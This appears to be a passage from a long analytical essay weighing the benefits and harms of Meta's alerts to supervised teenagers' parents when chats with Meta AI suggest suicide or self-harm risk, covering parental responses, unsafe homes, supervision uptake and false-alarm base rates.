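Teenagers can probably avoid Meta's alerts by confiding elsewhere more easily than they can avoid monitoring at school. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology told WBHM, in its report *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, that pupils with their own device can in effect afford to keep their messages private, while those who rely on a school laptop cannot. Any teenager who can open Instagram on a phone can probably open another chatbot there, usually for free.

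### Why many teenagers might keep talking

Some teenagers may want a parent to find out, like the Vienna patient, who confided in the therapist who spoke to the parents. Starting that conversation can be harder than having it, and with an alert they don't have to start it. No survey shows how common this wish is, and it doesn't account for the fears of the teenagers in Fox's study whose main worry was that their parents would find out.

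Others will forget about the alerts, or never take them in. In the 2022 school survey, fewer than half of the students who had signed a form for a school device remembered that it covered how the school would track them online. A notice that Meta sends in July may do little to change what a boy types in November. But if Meta then alerts his mother, he will remember the alerts from then on, and he may tell his friends. The effect of the alerts could therefore grow after the first few months, and an early study might miss that growth.

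Clinicians also keep most of their patients despite telling them about the exceptions to confidentiality. In Ford's experiment, 62% of students would have returned to the doctor who offered only conditional confidentiality. In the survey of young people in therapy, 61% had told a clinician about their suicidal thoughts at some point. Kafka and colleagues cite evidence that even a brief conversation about confidentiality makes adolescents more willing to talk about sensitive subjects. Fox and colleagues found that teenagers were more likely to disclose self-harm or suicidal thoughts to professionals who had asked directly.

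This is encouraging, but a clinician offers treatment and a relationship that develops over months, which make the risk of confiding worthwhile. A teenager can replace a chatbot in seconds. Supervised teenagers may be less easily deterred than others because they have already agreed to let a parent see some of what they do online, which suggests that many get on reasonably well with that parent. Some, though, will have agreed only because they couldn't have the account otherwise.

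### How many silent teenagers would be too many?

The alerts could be worthwhile even if they deter some teenagers from confiding. In a made-up example, 1,000 supervised teenagers are at risk and would confide in Meta AI if there were no alerts. If the alerts deter 30% of them, 300 say nothing and 700 still confide. If 80% of the remaining chats lead to an alert, 560 teenagers have a parent who receives one.

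If 560 parents are told and 300 teenagers stay silent, the alerts do net good as long as the average loss per silent teenager is less than about 1.9 times the average benefit per parent told (560 ÷ 300 ≈ 1.9).

The benefit is an average over all the alerts, including those that make things worse at home and those that tell parents what they already knew. The girl who stays silent loses only what the chat itself would have done for her, because without the alert system nobody would have told her parents anyway. How much that loss matters depends largely on whether she would have told anyone else.

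The answer changes quickly with the share who fall silent:

| Share who fall silent | Parents told | Silent teenagers | Alerts do net good if the average loss is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 100 | 7.2 times the average benefit |
| 20% | 640 | 200 | 3.2 times |
| 30% | 560 | 300 | 1.9 times |
| 44% | 448 | 440 | 1.0 times |
| 60% | 320 | 600 | 0.5 times |
| 88% | 96 | 880 | 0.1 times |

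At 10%, the alerts would be hard to argue against unless telling parents usually did little good. At about 44%, the alerts would do as much harm as good if one teenager's silence did as much harm as informing one parent did good. The bottom row matches the fall from 8% to 1% in the study of suicidal thoughts, and if chats followed that pattern, the alerts would be very hard to defend. The 30% figure is close to the share of visits that Connecticut's consent rule seems to have prevented, but that is a coincidence and doesn't make 30% a good estimate for a chatbot.

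If half of the 300 teenagers moved to another chatbot that served them equally well, only 150 would lose anything, and each of them could lose up to 3.7 times the average benefit, rather than 1.9 times, before the alerts did net harm. If all 300 lost out and only 40% of the remaining chats led to an alert, Meta would tell 280 parents rather than 560, and the limit would fall from 1.9 to 0.9.

The effect also depends on which teenagers stop confiding. If they are mostly those with the most serious plans, as the pattern of honesty in Fox's study suggests, the average loss will be higher than it would be for 300 chosen at random. If many of them fear a violent parent, their silence prevents some of the most harmful alerts, which raises the average benefit of the rest. But those teenagers would have given up the chat to avoid an alert.

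Meta could keep the share of teenagers who stay silent low for a while by saying little about the alerts, since teenagers won't avoid a system they don't know about. That would work until a teenager's parent received the first alert. The teenager would then learn about the system in a way that Fox and colleagues associate with later hiding things from therapists and lying to them, and would probably not raise the subject with Meta AI again.

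## What happens when a parent is told?

Even if a teenager keeps confiding in Meta AI and Meta alerts a parent, the alert may not help. The parent may already know about the problem, or may react in a way that makes it worse. No published study has followed families after an alert from Meta. The closest evidence comes from parents who use a monitoring app, and the rest comes mostly from hospitals, therapy and surveys.

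### What parents miss

Many parents don't know that their teenager has had suicidal thoughts. For *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents’ Suicidal Thoughts*, Jones, Boyd and colleagues (2019) interviewed 5,137 adolescents aged 11 to 17 from the Philadelphia area, along with an adult who was nearly always a parent. According to The Hospitalist's *Diverging agreement between parents and teens on teen suicidal thoughts* (2019), 413 of the adolescents said they had at some time thought about killing themselves. Half of their parents didn't know. Among parents whose teenager reported recurrent thoughts of death, three-quarters were unaware of them.

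Teenagers also denied having had suicidal thoughts in 48% of the cases where a parent reported them. Some of those parents were probably wrong, but some of the teenagers were probably hiding suicidal thoughts. So a teenager asked about an alert may well say it was nothing, and the parent can't safely treat that answer as proof of a false alarm.

Parents knew less about younger adolescents than about older ones, and fathers generally knew less than mothers. Parents were more likely to know if the teenager had already had psychiatric treatment. This evidence suggests that parents would learn most from an alert about a 13-year-old, who also has a weaker claim to privacy than a 17-year-old.

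A newer and much smaller study, *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* (O'Reilly, Dellucci and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap among 120 pairs of Latino teenagers and caregivers in a Midwestern city. Sixteen of the teenagers had thought about killing themselves in the previous two weeks, and ten of their caregivers did not report it. This happened more often in families with more conflict and less support. But the comparison probably included families whose teenagers had no such thoughts, so conflict may be linked to the thoughts themselves as much as to caregivers not knowing about them.

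A Canadian survey avoids that problem because it looks only at teenagers who were already struggling. *The Relationship Between Family Dynamics and Help-Seeking and Disclosure of Adolescent Self-Harm* (Hammond, Gravel and colleagues, 2025) uses survey data collected from 14- to 17-year-olds in Ontario in 2014 and 2015. Of those who had seriously considered suicide in the past year, 14.8% had told a parent or another relative, 52.5% had told someone outside the family and 32.7% had told nobody. The worse the family functioned, the less likely the teenager was to choose a relative over an outsider.

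Teenagers whose parents used more negative parenting, such as enforcing rules according to mood, were more likely to look online for help with suicidal thoughts. The survey predates today's chatbots, but if the same pattern holds for Meta AI, a disproportionate share of alerts would go to these parents. Teenagers who get on badly with a parent have more reason to refuse the supervision link, though, which may offset this.

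### How knowing could keep a teenager safe

Unlike a chatbot or a helpline, a parent can keep dangerous items out of reach of a teen at risk, which is called means restriction. *A Standard Protocol for the Clinical Management of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* explains that this works because suicidal thinking rises and falls, and people often decide to make an attempt within minutes to an hour, with very little planning. If the items are locked away during that time, the crisis may pass.

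Many parents haven't put firearms out of their teenager's reach. American adolescents with suicidal ideation are as likely as others to have access to a firearm at home, according to research cited in *An intervention to improve safe firearm storage for adolescents*. Some of those parents presumably don't know about the risk, and an alert could change that. Others know and haven't acted, and they need advice or practical help more than information.

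A parent can also stay close by for a night or a weekend. There is little direct evidence on how much this protects a teenager, although it fits what is known about short crises. In several large studies, closer parental monitoring was associated with less self-harm or fewer suicide attempts. But these studies mostly measured parents' everyday behavior, and teenagers who get on well with their parents may be both easier to monitor and less at risk.

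The third way is treatment, which teenagers often can't get unless a parent finds a therapist, pays and drives them there. According to The Hospitalist, more than two-thirds of adolescents with suicidal thoughts get no medical help, and Jones and colleagues suspect this is partly because their parents don't know. *Perceived need and barriers to adolescent mental health care* similarly found that unmet needs were more common where parents knew little or nothing about their teenager's feelings. Even after a parent finds out, a suicidal teenager may wait months for an appointment.

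### Trials in which a clinician guided the parent

Parents act on clinicians' advice to restrict access to dangerous items. *A Standard Protocol* reports that several randomised trials found lasting improvements in safety at home, generally in how families stored these items, after clinicians counselled patients or the parents of young people at risk. The trials were too small to show how many suicides the counselling prevented.

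Runyan, Becker and colleagues (2016) trained 16 emergency clinicians at a large American children's hospital to counsel parents whose children were going home after treatment for suicidality (*Lethal Means Counseling for Parents of Youth Seeking Emergency Care for Suicidality*). Of the 114 parents interviewed later, 76% said all the medicines at home were locked up, up from fewer than 10% at the time of the visit. All the parents with guns said the guns were locked, up from 67%. That is a big change after one conversation, but the study had no comparison group, and nearly half of the counselled parents were not interviewed.

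*Impact of cable lock distribution on firearm securement* describes a trial of 200 caregivers who had brought a child to an emergency department for a mental-health evaluation. All of them received counselling, and half, chosen at random, also got two free gun locks. The locks made little difference a month later, partly because most families in both groups had already secured their firearms. The trial can't show what the counselling achieved, because everyone received it.

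Even with guidance, parents find it hard to restrict a suicidal adolescent's access to lethal means. *What parents tell us about the complex reality of lethal means restriction* (Kritzik, Klimes-Dougan and Cullen, 2025) comments on interviews in which parents described difficulties at every stage, including strain on the whole family. It calls for better training for the professionals who advise parents, and for policies that leave less of the work to parents.

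Trials of family-based treatment have had mixed results. Asarnow, Hughes and colleagues (2017) tested a cognitive-behavioural family treatment with 42 young people who had recently attempted suicide or harmed themselves. Over about three months, nobody who received it attempted suicide, while an estimated third of the comparison group did. In a 2010 trial of 66 adolescents, Diamond and colleagues found that a therapy aimed at repairing trust between parent and teenager reduced suicidal thoughts more than usual care did. In their larger trial of 129, published in 2019, the therapy did no better than supportive therapy for the teenager combined with education sessions for the parents.

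The biggest trial was discouraging. Cottrell, Wright-Hughes and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 832 British 11- to 17-year-olds, all of whom had harmed themselves at least twice, to family therapy or usual care. Within 18 months, 28% of the family-therapy group and 25% of the others had gone to hospital after harming themselves again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result shows that involving the family in treatment, even with a trained therapist, does not reliably prevent self-harm. It doesn't show that parents are unimportant, because usual care was also real treatment and could involve them.

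In every one of these studies, a professional had met the family, and most of the teenagers were already receiving care. Meta sends parents only a notice and some reading material. The trials show what parents can achieve with professional help, so their results are closer to an upper limit on how much the alerts could help than to a forecast.

### What parents did after an app alerted them

Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) studied a system much closer to Meta's in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*. They surveyed 217 American parents who paid for MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's texts, searches and social media. All had recently received a suicide risk alert, and most answered the survey within two days of the alert.

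For 32% of these parents, the alert was the first they had heard of any such risk. That is a smaller share than the half in Philadelphia, probably because worried parents are more likely to buy monitoring software. About three-quarters of the children had already received professional help. About 70% of parents opened the alert within five minutes.

| What parents did after the alert | Share |
|---|---|
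| Asked directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked directly about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the child's time alone | Nearly half |
| Locked away or looked for dangerous items | About a third |
| Limited the child's phone or other device | Nearly a third |
| Limited time with friends | Just under 10% |
| "Reminded" the child how good they had it, or how much their parents had done for them | 4% to 9%, depending on the remark |

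Parents mostly responded as a clinician would hope. Telling the child they were loved was among the most common responses, and punishing or ignoring the child was among the least common. But only about a third of parents took steps towards means restriction, the action with the best evidence, and a quarter never asked about suicidal thoughts even though the alert had worried them.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the parents rated their nervousness at about 2 and their hopelessness below 1, and the thought they endorsed most was that the family would get through this. On average, they did not show the panic that Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation fears. But they had each received about 15 such alerts on average, and a parent who gets a first alert from Instagram, and whose child has no history of treatment, could be much more frightened.

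Sixty-two percent of parents thought the alert had improved their relationship with their child and 35% saw no effect, but about a quarter said it had damaged their child's trust in them. Burke and colleagues suggest that a child may see the alert as an invasion of privacy, especially if nobody had properly explained the monitoring.

These results are encouraging, but they probably make the alerts look better than they are. Burke and colleagues left out parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, and those who took part were probably more interested in mental health than most. The study also surveyed only parents. *An investigation of family functioning among caregiver adolescent dyads* surveyed families seeking emergency care for a suicidal teenager. The teenagers' reports of family problems were associated with worse anxiety and depression, but the caregivers' reports were not.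 A parent's view that things are better at home may therefore be weak evidence on its own.

MMGuardian's customers could also apparently look at what the app had flagged, and sometimes saw at once that it was slang or about somebody else. A parent alerted by Meta has to start by asking the teen about it.

### When parents react badly

Teenagers report worse effects than parents do. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, teenagers whose therapists had ever told their parents without their agreement most often said that it had harmed their relationship with their parents and made them less willing to be honest at home. They also reported worse depression and stronger urges to hurt themselves. Those whose therapists had told parents only with their agreement mostly reported no effect on the relationship.

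The parents in one study mostly felt closer to their child, while the teenagers in another felt either no change or harm. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies covered different families, and the parents found out in different ways. But nobody has asked a parent and their teenager about the same alert, and until somebody does, it would be risky to rely on the parents' version.

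Disbelief is one of the more common problems. Parents sometimes mistake self-harm for attention-seeking, and many later regret not acting sooner, according to research reviewed in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*. The paper also cites a study of adolescents hospitalized after a suicide attempt, in which 62.5% had tried to talk to their parents beforehand and felt unheard. An alert from Meta might persuade such parents to take the danger seriously because it comes from outside the family. But they might just as easily dismiss the alert, particularly if an earlier one had been a false alarm, such as one triggered by a song lyric.

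Parents' anger often comes from fear. Parents interviewed for *Parents' Attitudes Toward and Experience of Non-Suicidal Self-Injury in Adolescents* said they had blamed their children because they were nervous or afraid the child would later die by suicide. A few were angry because they believed the child was using self-injury to get their own way. In *The dynamic developmental process of adolescent non-suicidal self-injury disclosure*, one adolescent said their mother had never offered comfort, only something closer to criticism, and some parents avoided the subject. These are small interview studies, so they can't show how common these reactions are.

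Other research finds that parents' responses are mixed. *Characterizing Adolescent Disclosures of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior to Parents* (Bettis, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) found that adolescents in psychiatric hospital reported both supportive and dismissive responses, and that more than half had told a parent directly. The 1,495 adolescents in *Disclosures of self-injurious thoughts and behaviors to parents* (2023) described a similar range after a therapy disclosure, from parents who arranged treatment to parents who restricted whom their children saw and where they went.

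Parents are especially likely to make the mistake of taking the phone away after an alert from Meta, because they will naturally connect the danger with the app. There can be good reasons to take it, for instance if a teenager is reading material that encourages self-harm. But the phone is also how she reaches her friends, whom most teenagers tell first, and how she would contact a helpline at night. Burke and colleagues warn that teenagers may see such limits as punishment for being at risk and disclose less in future. A teenager who loses her phone over a message to Meta AI would probably see it as punishment.

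Professionals, like parents, sometimes respond to self-harm in ways that don't help. In *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses*, a third of participants described an adult's response to their self-harm that had not helped, and in most of these cases the adult was a professional. An untrained parent who has just received an alert and has little time to think should not have to meet a higher standard than a clinic.

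### LGBTQ teenagers and unsafe homes

For some teenagers, a parent's anger is a much more serious danger. *Family Rejection as a Predictor of Negative Health Outcomes* (Ryan, Huebner and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 224 lesbian, gay and bisexual adults aged 21 to 25. Those whose families had strongly rejected them as teenagers were 8.4 times as likely to have attempted suicide as those who had faced little or no rejection.

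That figure relies on people's memories and a modest, non-random sample, and it cannot prove that rejection caused the attempts. It also covers only families who knew or suspected. An alert from Meta would not out a teen directly, but a frightened parent might press their child for the reason or search the child's phone for it. How often this would happen is unknown.

The MMGuardian survey provides little information about these families. The parents surveyed described only about half of their children as heterosexual, so many already knew or at least wondered about their child's sexuality, whereas the teenagers with the most to lose are those whose parents have no idea.

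Abuse raises a harder problem, because the parent who gets the alert may be the abuser. Dube and colleagues (2001) studied more than 17,000 American adults and found that people who had experienced any one of several kinds of childhood abuse or household trouble were two to five times as likely to have attempted suicide. This study also relies on people's memories, but many others have found a link between abuse and suicide attempts. The Youth Endowment Fund found that teenage victims of serious violence in England and Wales are more likely than other teenagers to use chatbots for mental-health support, though nobody knows how many of them suffered that violence at home.

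A boy might tell Meta AI that he wants to hurt himself because his stepfather hits him. If his stepfather supervises the boy's account, the alert goes to him. The alert won't include the boy's words, but the stepfather may guess what they were about. The boy could then face another beating, and he would have good reason never to mention the violence to anyone again.

Meta has not announced any exception for unsafe homes. Its July post does not mention abuse or say whether a reviewer who reads about violence in a chat may hold back the alert or contact someone else. Clinicians who suspect abuse have some discretion of this kind. Meta AI may suggest that the teenager talk to another trusted adult, but the alert goes only to the supervising parent. Meta could address this by letting teenagers choose in advance which adult receives the alert.

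Supervision gives some protection because the teenager has to agree to it. But a controlling parent can make agreement a condition of having a phone, so consent may mean least in some of the families that most need an exception to parental notification.

Illness in the family is a milder version of the same problem. In a study of insurance records described by the University of Pittsburgh, children had nearly double the hazard of a suicide attempt or self-harm if a parent had a history of a suicide attempt, alcohol-related disease or substance use. Some alerts will therefore reach parents who are themselves struggling. These parents may still be able to help. More than half the parents in the MMGuardian survey had at some time thought about suicide, and some may have understood their child better because of it.

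### The advice that comes with the alert

Much depends on whether Meta's resources can help frightened parents respond well. In its announcement, Meta doesn't say what the resources cover, who wrote them or whether they were tested with parents.

Experts agree on much of the advice parents should get. Parents should ask their child directly about suicide. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Have a Conversation With Your Patient About Suicide Risk* tells clinicians to challenge two myths with families: that talking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head, and that young people who talk about it only want attention. Burke and colleagues think the first myth is one reason some worried parents never ask. Parents should also listen and accept the child's feelings before trying to solve the problem. Deconstructing Stigma's *When Teens Turn to Self-Harm* recommends that parents stay observant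 but put open communication first. It also says that self-harm and suicidal behaviour are different but can overlap.

Help with wording isn't enough on its own. The trials suggest that the most useful sentence in any alert would be a request that the parent put dangerous items out of reach that day, before anyone has established how serious the risk is. Doing so does little harm if the alert is mistaken. Meta's announcement doesn't mention restricting access to dangerous items. The linked resources may well cover it, but a parent has to open them first, and Meta hasn't said how many do.

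The advice also has to suit a parent who knows very little, so guidance written for parents who have found a diary or had a call from a school doesn't quite fit. Parents need to know that the alert could be wrong, that a denial doesn't settle the matter, and what to do if their child asks how they found out. It is probably best for them to be honest about the alert from the start, since a teenager who later discovers a cover story has another reason not to trust them.

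Parents may need to agree with each other too. In the MMGuardian survey, 18.5% of parents who shared care of their child reported little or no agreement with the other parent about the risk and how to respond. If Meta alerts a divorced father, he has to decide whether to call his former wife, and a general tip sheet is unlikely to resolve that question.

The biggest difference between a clinician and an article is that a clinician can ask follow-up questions. When survey responses suggested suicidal thoughts, O'Reilly and colleagues contacted the teenager within 24 hours to assess the risk, and also contacted the caregiver. They did this for 21 possible cases and judged none of the teenagers to be in imminent danger. Meta could offer parents something similar without employing clinicians by putting a helpline number for parents at the top of the alert. According to Deconstructing Stigma,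 the American 988 line also supports parents.

### Which families would gain, and how many?

An alert is most likely to help when the parent doesn't know about a real risk, the teenager is reasonably safe with that parent, and the parent can still do something practical. A 14-year-old with no therapist, an unlocked cabinet at home and a mother who would be horrified but kind is close to the ideal case. If the parents already know and the teenager sees a therapist, an alert may add little unless it shows that things have suddenly got worse.

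Harm is most likely where the parent is violent or would reject the teenager over whatever is troubling them. Many other families argue a lot but are not dangerous, and for them the evidence is mixed. The Ontario survey suggests that teenagers in troubled families are less likely to tell relatives about suicidal thoughts, so an alert is more likely to tell these parents something they don't know. These parents may also be less able to respond well. Good guidance would probably make the biggest difference for these families, because a parent who loses their temper out of fear is easier to calm than a violent one.

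Nobody knows how many supervised families fall into each group. In the MMGuardian survey, only about 3% of parents thought the alert had harmed their overall relationship with their child, but those parents had chosen to take part, and an abusive parent is unlikely to report the abuse. The survey by Fox and colleagues is biased in the opposite direction, because all its teenagers had been in treatment and few were heterosexual. Neither survey is representative of the families who use Meta's supervision tools.

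Meta could learn more than anyone else about what happens after an alert by inviting parents and teenagers to answer separate, confidential surveys a few weeks later. It could ask whether the parent had already known, what the parent did and whether the teenager felt safer. The teenager's survey would need care, because a violent parent might be watching her answer. Some of the worst cases would still be missing, but the results would show whether most teenagers agree with their parents that the alert helped.

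## How many teenagers at risk would the alerts reach, and how many alerts would be false?

Alerts would miss most teenagers at risk, however good Meta's software is, because these teenagers don't use Meta AI or their accounts aren't linked to a parent. If few enough of the teenagers whose chats Meta checks are really at risk, false alarms will outnumber true alerts even when the software seldom makes a mistake.

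### From a teenager at risk to an informed parent

The table starts with 1,000 American teenagers at risk and covers the six steps that lead to a parent being informed. The third column contains assumptions, most of them generous to Meta.

| Step | Evidence | Assumed | Teenagers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Meta AI | 20% of US teenagers in autumn 2025 | 20% | 200 |
| Has a supervised account | Under 10% of teenagers on Instagram in late 2022, but more now | 20% | 40 |
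| Types something that reveals the risk | 12% of US teenagers had used any chatbot for emotional support or advice | 50% | 20 |
| Software flags the chat | No figure from Meta | 90% | 18 |
| Reviewer approves the alert | No figure from Meta | 95% | 17 |
| Parent reads the alert | About 70% of surveyed MMGuardian customers opened theirs within five minutes | 90% | 15 |

On these assumptions, the parents of 15 of the 1,000 teenagers would find out. The first two steps remove 960 teenagers. Perfect detection would raise the total only to 17, whereas supervision of every account would raise it to 77. So Meta could reach far more families by getting them to use supervision than by improving its detection.

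A supporter could fairly reply that Meta can't alert anyone about a teenager who never opens its chatbot. Parents find out about 15 of the 20 supervised teenagers who reveal a risk to Meta AI. Both this figure and the earlier one are correct on these assumptions. The earlier one is the better guide to how much the alerts could do about teenage suicide, while this one better shows how well they work for the families who have them.

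The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they aren't. Unhappy teenagers are more likely than others to talk to a chatbot about their feelings, so the third step may exclude fewer of them than of teenagers in general. Teenagers who get on badly with their parents are probably less likely to accept supervision, and some who accept it will avoid saying anything that could trigger an alert.

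### How many accounts are supervised?

By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on supervision, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report that Social Media Today quotes. This seems to be the most recent figure published in the press, and it is almost four years old. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* also reports that child-safety experts inside Meta had long warned against relying on such tools because so few families used them.

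In April 2026 Meta said that the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year, but it gave no starting number. If the total number of teenagers on Instagram stayed about the same, the share with supervised accounts might have risen from 5% in 2025 to slightly more than 10% now, or from 10% to above 20%.

Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, according to testimony in the state's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The alerts could cover about 9,800 of these teenagers if 5% had supervised accounts, and about 39,000 if 20% did.

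Meta has previously reported growth or retention without the underlying numbers. In 2021 it announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set up Take a Break, an Instagram reminder to stop scrolling, kept it on. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted in August 2026 that Meta had not mentioned that only 1 or 2% of accounts had set it up. He was testifying at the trial of a case brought against Meta by 29 US states. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that Mosseri also couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls turned on.

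According to internal documents shown at the same trial, adoption was 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. Mosseri said that use of one of the features had since improved significantly, and that Meta later turned the features on by default in Teen Accounts. This suggests that adoption was low more because users had to opt in than because they disliked the tools. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, said Quiet Mode was also hard to find in the app.

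Most teenagers keep the settings they are given. Meta says that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds stay in the default restrictions of Teen Accounts. The figure does not cover supervision, which a parent and a teenager must both accept. Supervision would also be harder to turn on by default than a reminder, because Meta would first have to work out which adult is the teenager's parent.

Parents who link their account to their child's may not keep paying attention. Among families that had turned on supervision by the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of parents had changed any of their child's settings. Some may have been happy with the settings, but others probably linked the accounts and forgot about it. Even those who forgot could respond quickly to a message about suicide, particularly if it came by text, as the search alerts can. In its July announcement, Meta doesn't say how it delivers the chat alerts.

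### A test of Meta's other safety tools

Fairplay bases its doubts about the alerts on a study of Meta's earlier tools for teenagers. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) covers, among other things, tools meant to protect teenagers from inappropriate contact and sensitive content. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and now one of the company's best-known critics, tried them in March 2025 using test Teen Accounts. Fairplay says that in June and July he worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, so that the group could independently verify his testing.

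Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) reports that the study evaluated 47 tools and judged 64% of them (about 30) ineffective. It found that 17% (eight) worked as Meta described, which leaves about nine in between. Fairplay later described the failures as "ineffective or nonexistent", so the 64% evidently includes both tools that did not work and tools that testers could not find. Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive.

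The study counted tools and did not measure how often each one worked, so its 64% figure is not the chance that an alert will fail. It was also finished about a year before the chat alerts existed, and a tool that hides certain posts has little in common with software that reads a conversation and passes it to a person. The campaign groups behind the report, including Fairplay and the Molly Rose Foundation, already had opinions about Meta when they began, though the academic check makes that less of a concern. The study is a good reason to want evidence that the alerts work before relying on them.

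The method would suit the alerts. Testers could link a test teenager's account to a test parent's, type scripted messages to Meta AI and record whether an alert arrived and how long it took. Because they would know which scripts described a real risk, they could count how many of those triggered no alert, which Meta can't easily do with real chats.

False alarms would be harder to measure this way. If testers ran 300 ordinary chats and received no alerts, the true rate of false alerts could still be as high as 1%, because a system with that rate would send no alerts in 300 chats about one time in twenty. If a million teenagers each had one ordinary chat, a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false alerts.

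### Why false alarms can outnumber true ones

Suppose Meta's software checks the chats of 1,000,000 supervised teenagers, 1% of whom are at risk. If it catches 90% of those 10,000 teenagers, it produces 9,000 true flags and misses 1,000 teenagers. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000, it produces 9,900 false flags, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

This happens because there are 99 safe teenagers for every one at risk, so even a small error rate among the safe ones produces many false flags. The lower the share of teenagers who are at risk, called the base rate, the larger the share of flags that are false. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same software would produce 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones.

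OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most useful published estimate of the base rate for a chatbot. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The table shows the weekly user figure alongside the two assumed ones.

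| Share at risk | True flags | False flags | Teenagers missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 0.15% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |

OpenAI's estimate can't be applied directly to Meta AI. It covers users of all ages, and teenagers may well differ from adults. People may also use ChatGPT differently from a chatbot inside Instagram. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its figures could change substantially as its methods improve. The 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while Meta's rule also covers self-harm and ambiguous remarks.

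The base rate could be much higher if "at risk" meant something milder. In the Philadelphia study by Jones and colleagues, about 8% of the adolescents said they had at some time thought about killing themselves. If all of them counted as at risk, and the software caught 90% of them, 89% of its flags would be right. But many of those adolescents were no longer having such thoughts, and most would not have mentioned them to a chatbot that week. A company could make its alerts look far more accurate by defining risk loosely, even if the same families received the same alerts. Any accuracy figure Meta publishes will mean little unless Meta also says what it counted as a correct alert.

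The length of time matters too. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of safe teenagers every week, chosen at random each time, about 41% of them would have had at least one false flag after a year. The real share would probably be lower, because the flags would fall repeatedly on the same teenagers, such as a boy who jokes about death or a girl who writes dark fiction, and their parents would get most of the false alarms. Because false flags add up over time, an error rate is of little use unless we know whether it applies to each message, each chat or each teenager per week.

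### How accurate might the software be?

The 90% and 1% are assumptions, and today's models could plausibly do better. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested almost always recommended outside help when a user stated a suicidal thought outright, and a model that does this should also be able to flag such statements. But the chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested often missed hints. Meta's system might detect more of them because it only has to detect risk, while a chatbot also has to hold a conversation.

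Neither result is much use for estimating how often false alarms occur. Every conversation that Nepal and colleagues ran began with a statement about suicide, so a program that recommended a helpline to everyone would have scored 100%. To measure false alarms, researchers need a large number of ordinary chats, including ones that are easy to misread, such as those about song lyrics, history essays and worries about a friend.

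Reducing false flags would help more than catching the remaining teenagers at risk. If 0.15% of teenagers are at risk, wrongly flagging 0.1% of safe teenagers instead of 1% would cut false flags from 9,985 to about 1,000 and raise the share of flags that are correct from 12% to 57%. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would find 150 more teenagers at risk but leave nearly all the false flags.

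If Meta lowers the threshold for an alert, the same model finds more teenagers at risk but also flags more who are safe. OpenAI describes this as a tradeoff between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system detects. It says a company has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. A better model can improve both precision and recall.

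Some of OpenAI's other percentages concern the model's replies, not its ability to detect users in danger. In automated tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, a version of GPT-5 gave replies that met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. If trained clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is acceptable, Meta's reviewers will probably also disagree about whether some teenagers are in danger.

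### What a reviewer can correct

Human review is the best protection against the false alerts that a low base rate causes, because reviewers see only flagged chats, where real risk is far more common than in chats overall. In the case with 0.15% at risk, the software produces 1,350 true flags and 9,985 false ones. If reviewers rejected 90% of the false flags and mistakenly rejected 5% of the true ones, parents would receive about 1,280 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so 56% of alerts would be right.

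Meta's rule for ambiguous chats undoes part of this. Suppose 40% of the false flags come from chats that a reviewer can't confidently dismiss, such as a bleak joke with no context. If reviewers must approve all of those, they can reject only the other 60%. Suppose the rule also prevents them from wrongly rejecting any true flags.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
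| No review | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Reviewers reject most doubtful chats | About 1,280 | About 1,000 | 56% |
| Reviewers approve every ambiguous chat | 1,350 | About 4,000 | 25% |

The rule for ambiguous chats identifies nearly 70 more teenagers at risk but adds about 3,000 false alarms, or roughly 44 for each extra teenager. This is the right ratio for judging the rule, rather than the average of about three false alerts for each true one, because most of the true alerts would have gone out without the rule. The ratio of 44 depends entirely on the assumed figures. Meta could calculate the real ratio from its reviewers' decisions if it later learned which of the teenagers were at risk.

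Police in New Mexico have received reports from Meta without this kind of check. Meta's reports of suspected child sexual exploitation reach a state investigation unit, whose commander, Jonathan Talley, testified that most were "junk tips". Officers needed a warrant to look at the contents of about three-quarters of them, because nobody at Meta had reviewed those reports first. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that this practice placed an unusual burden on the police.

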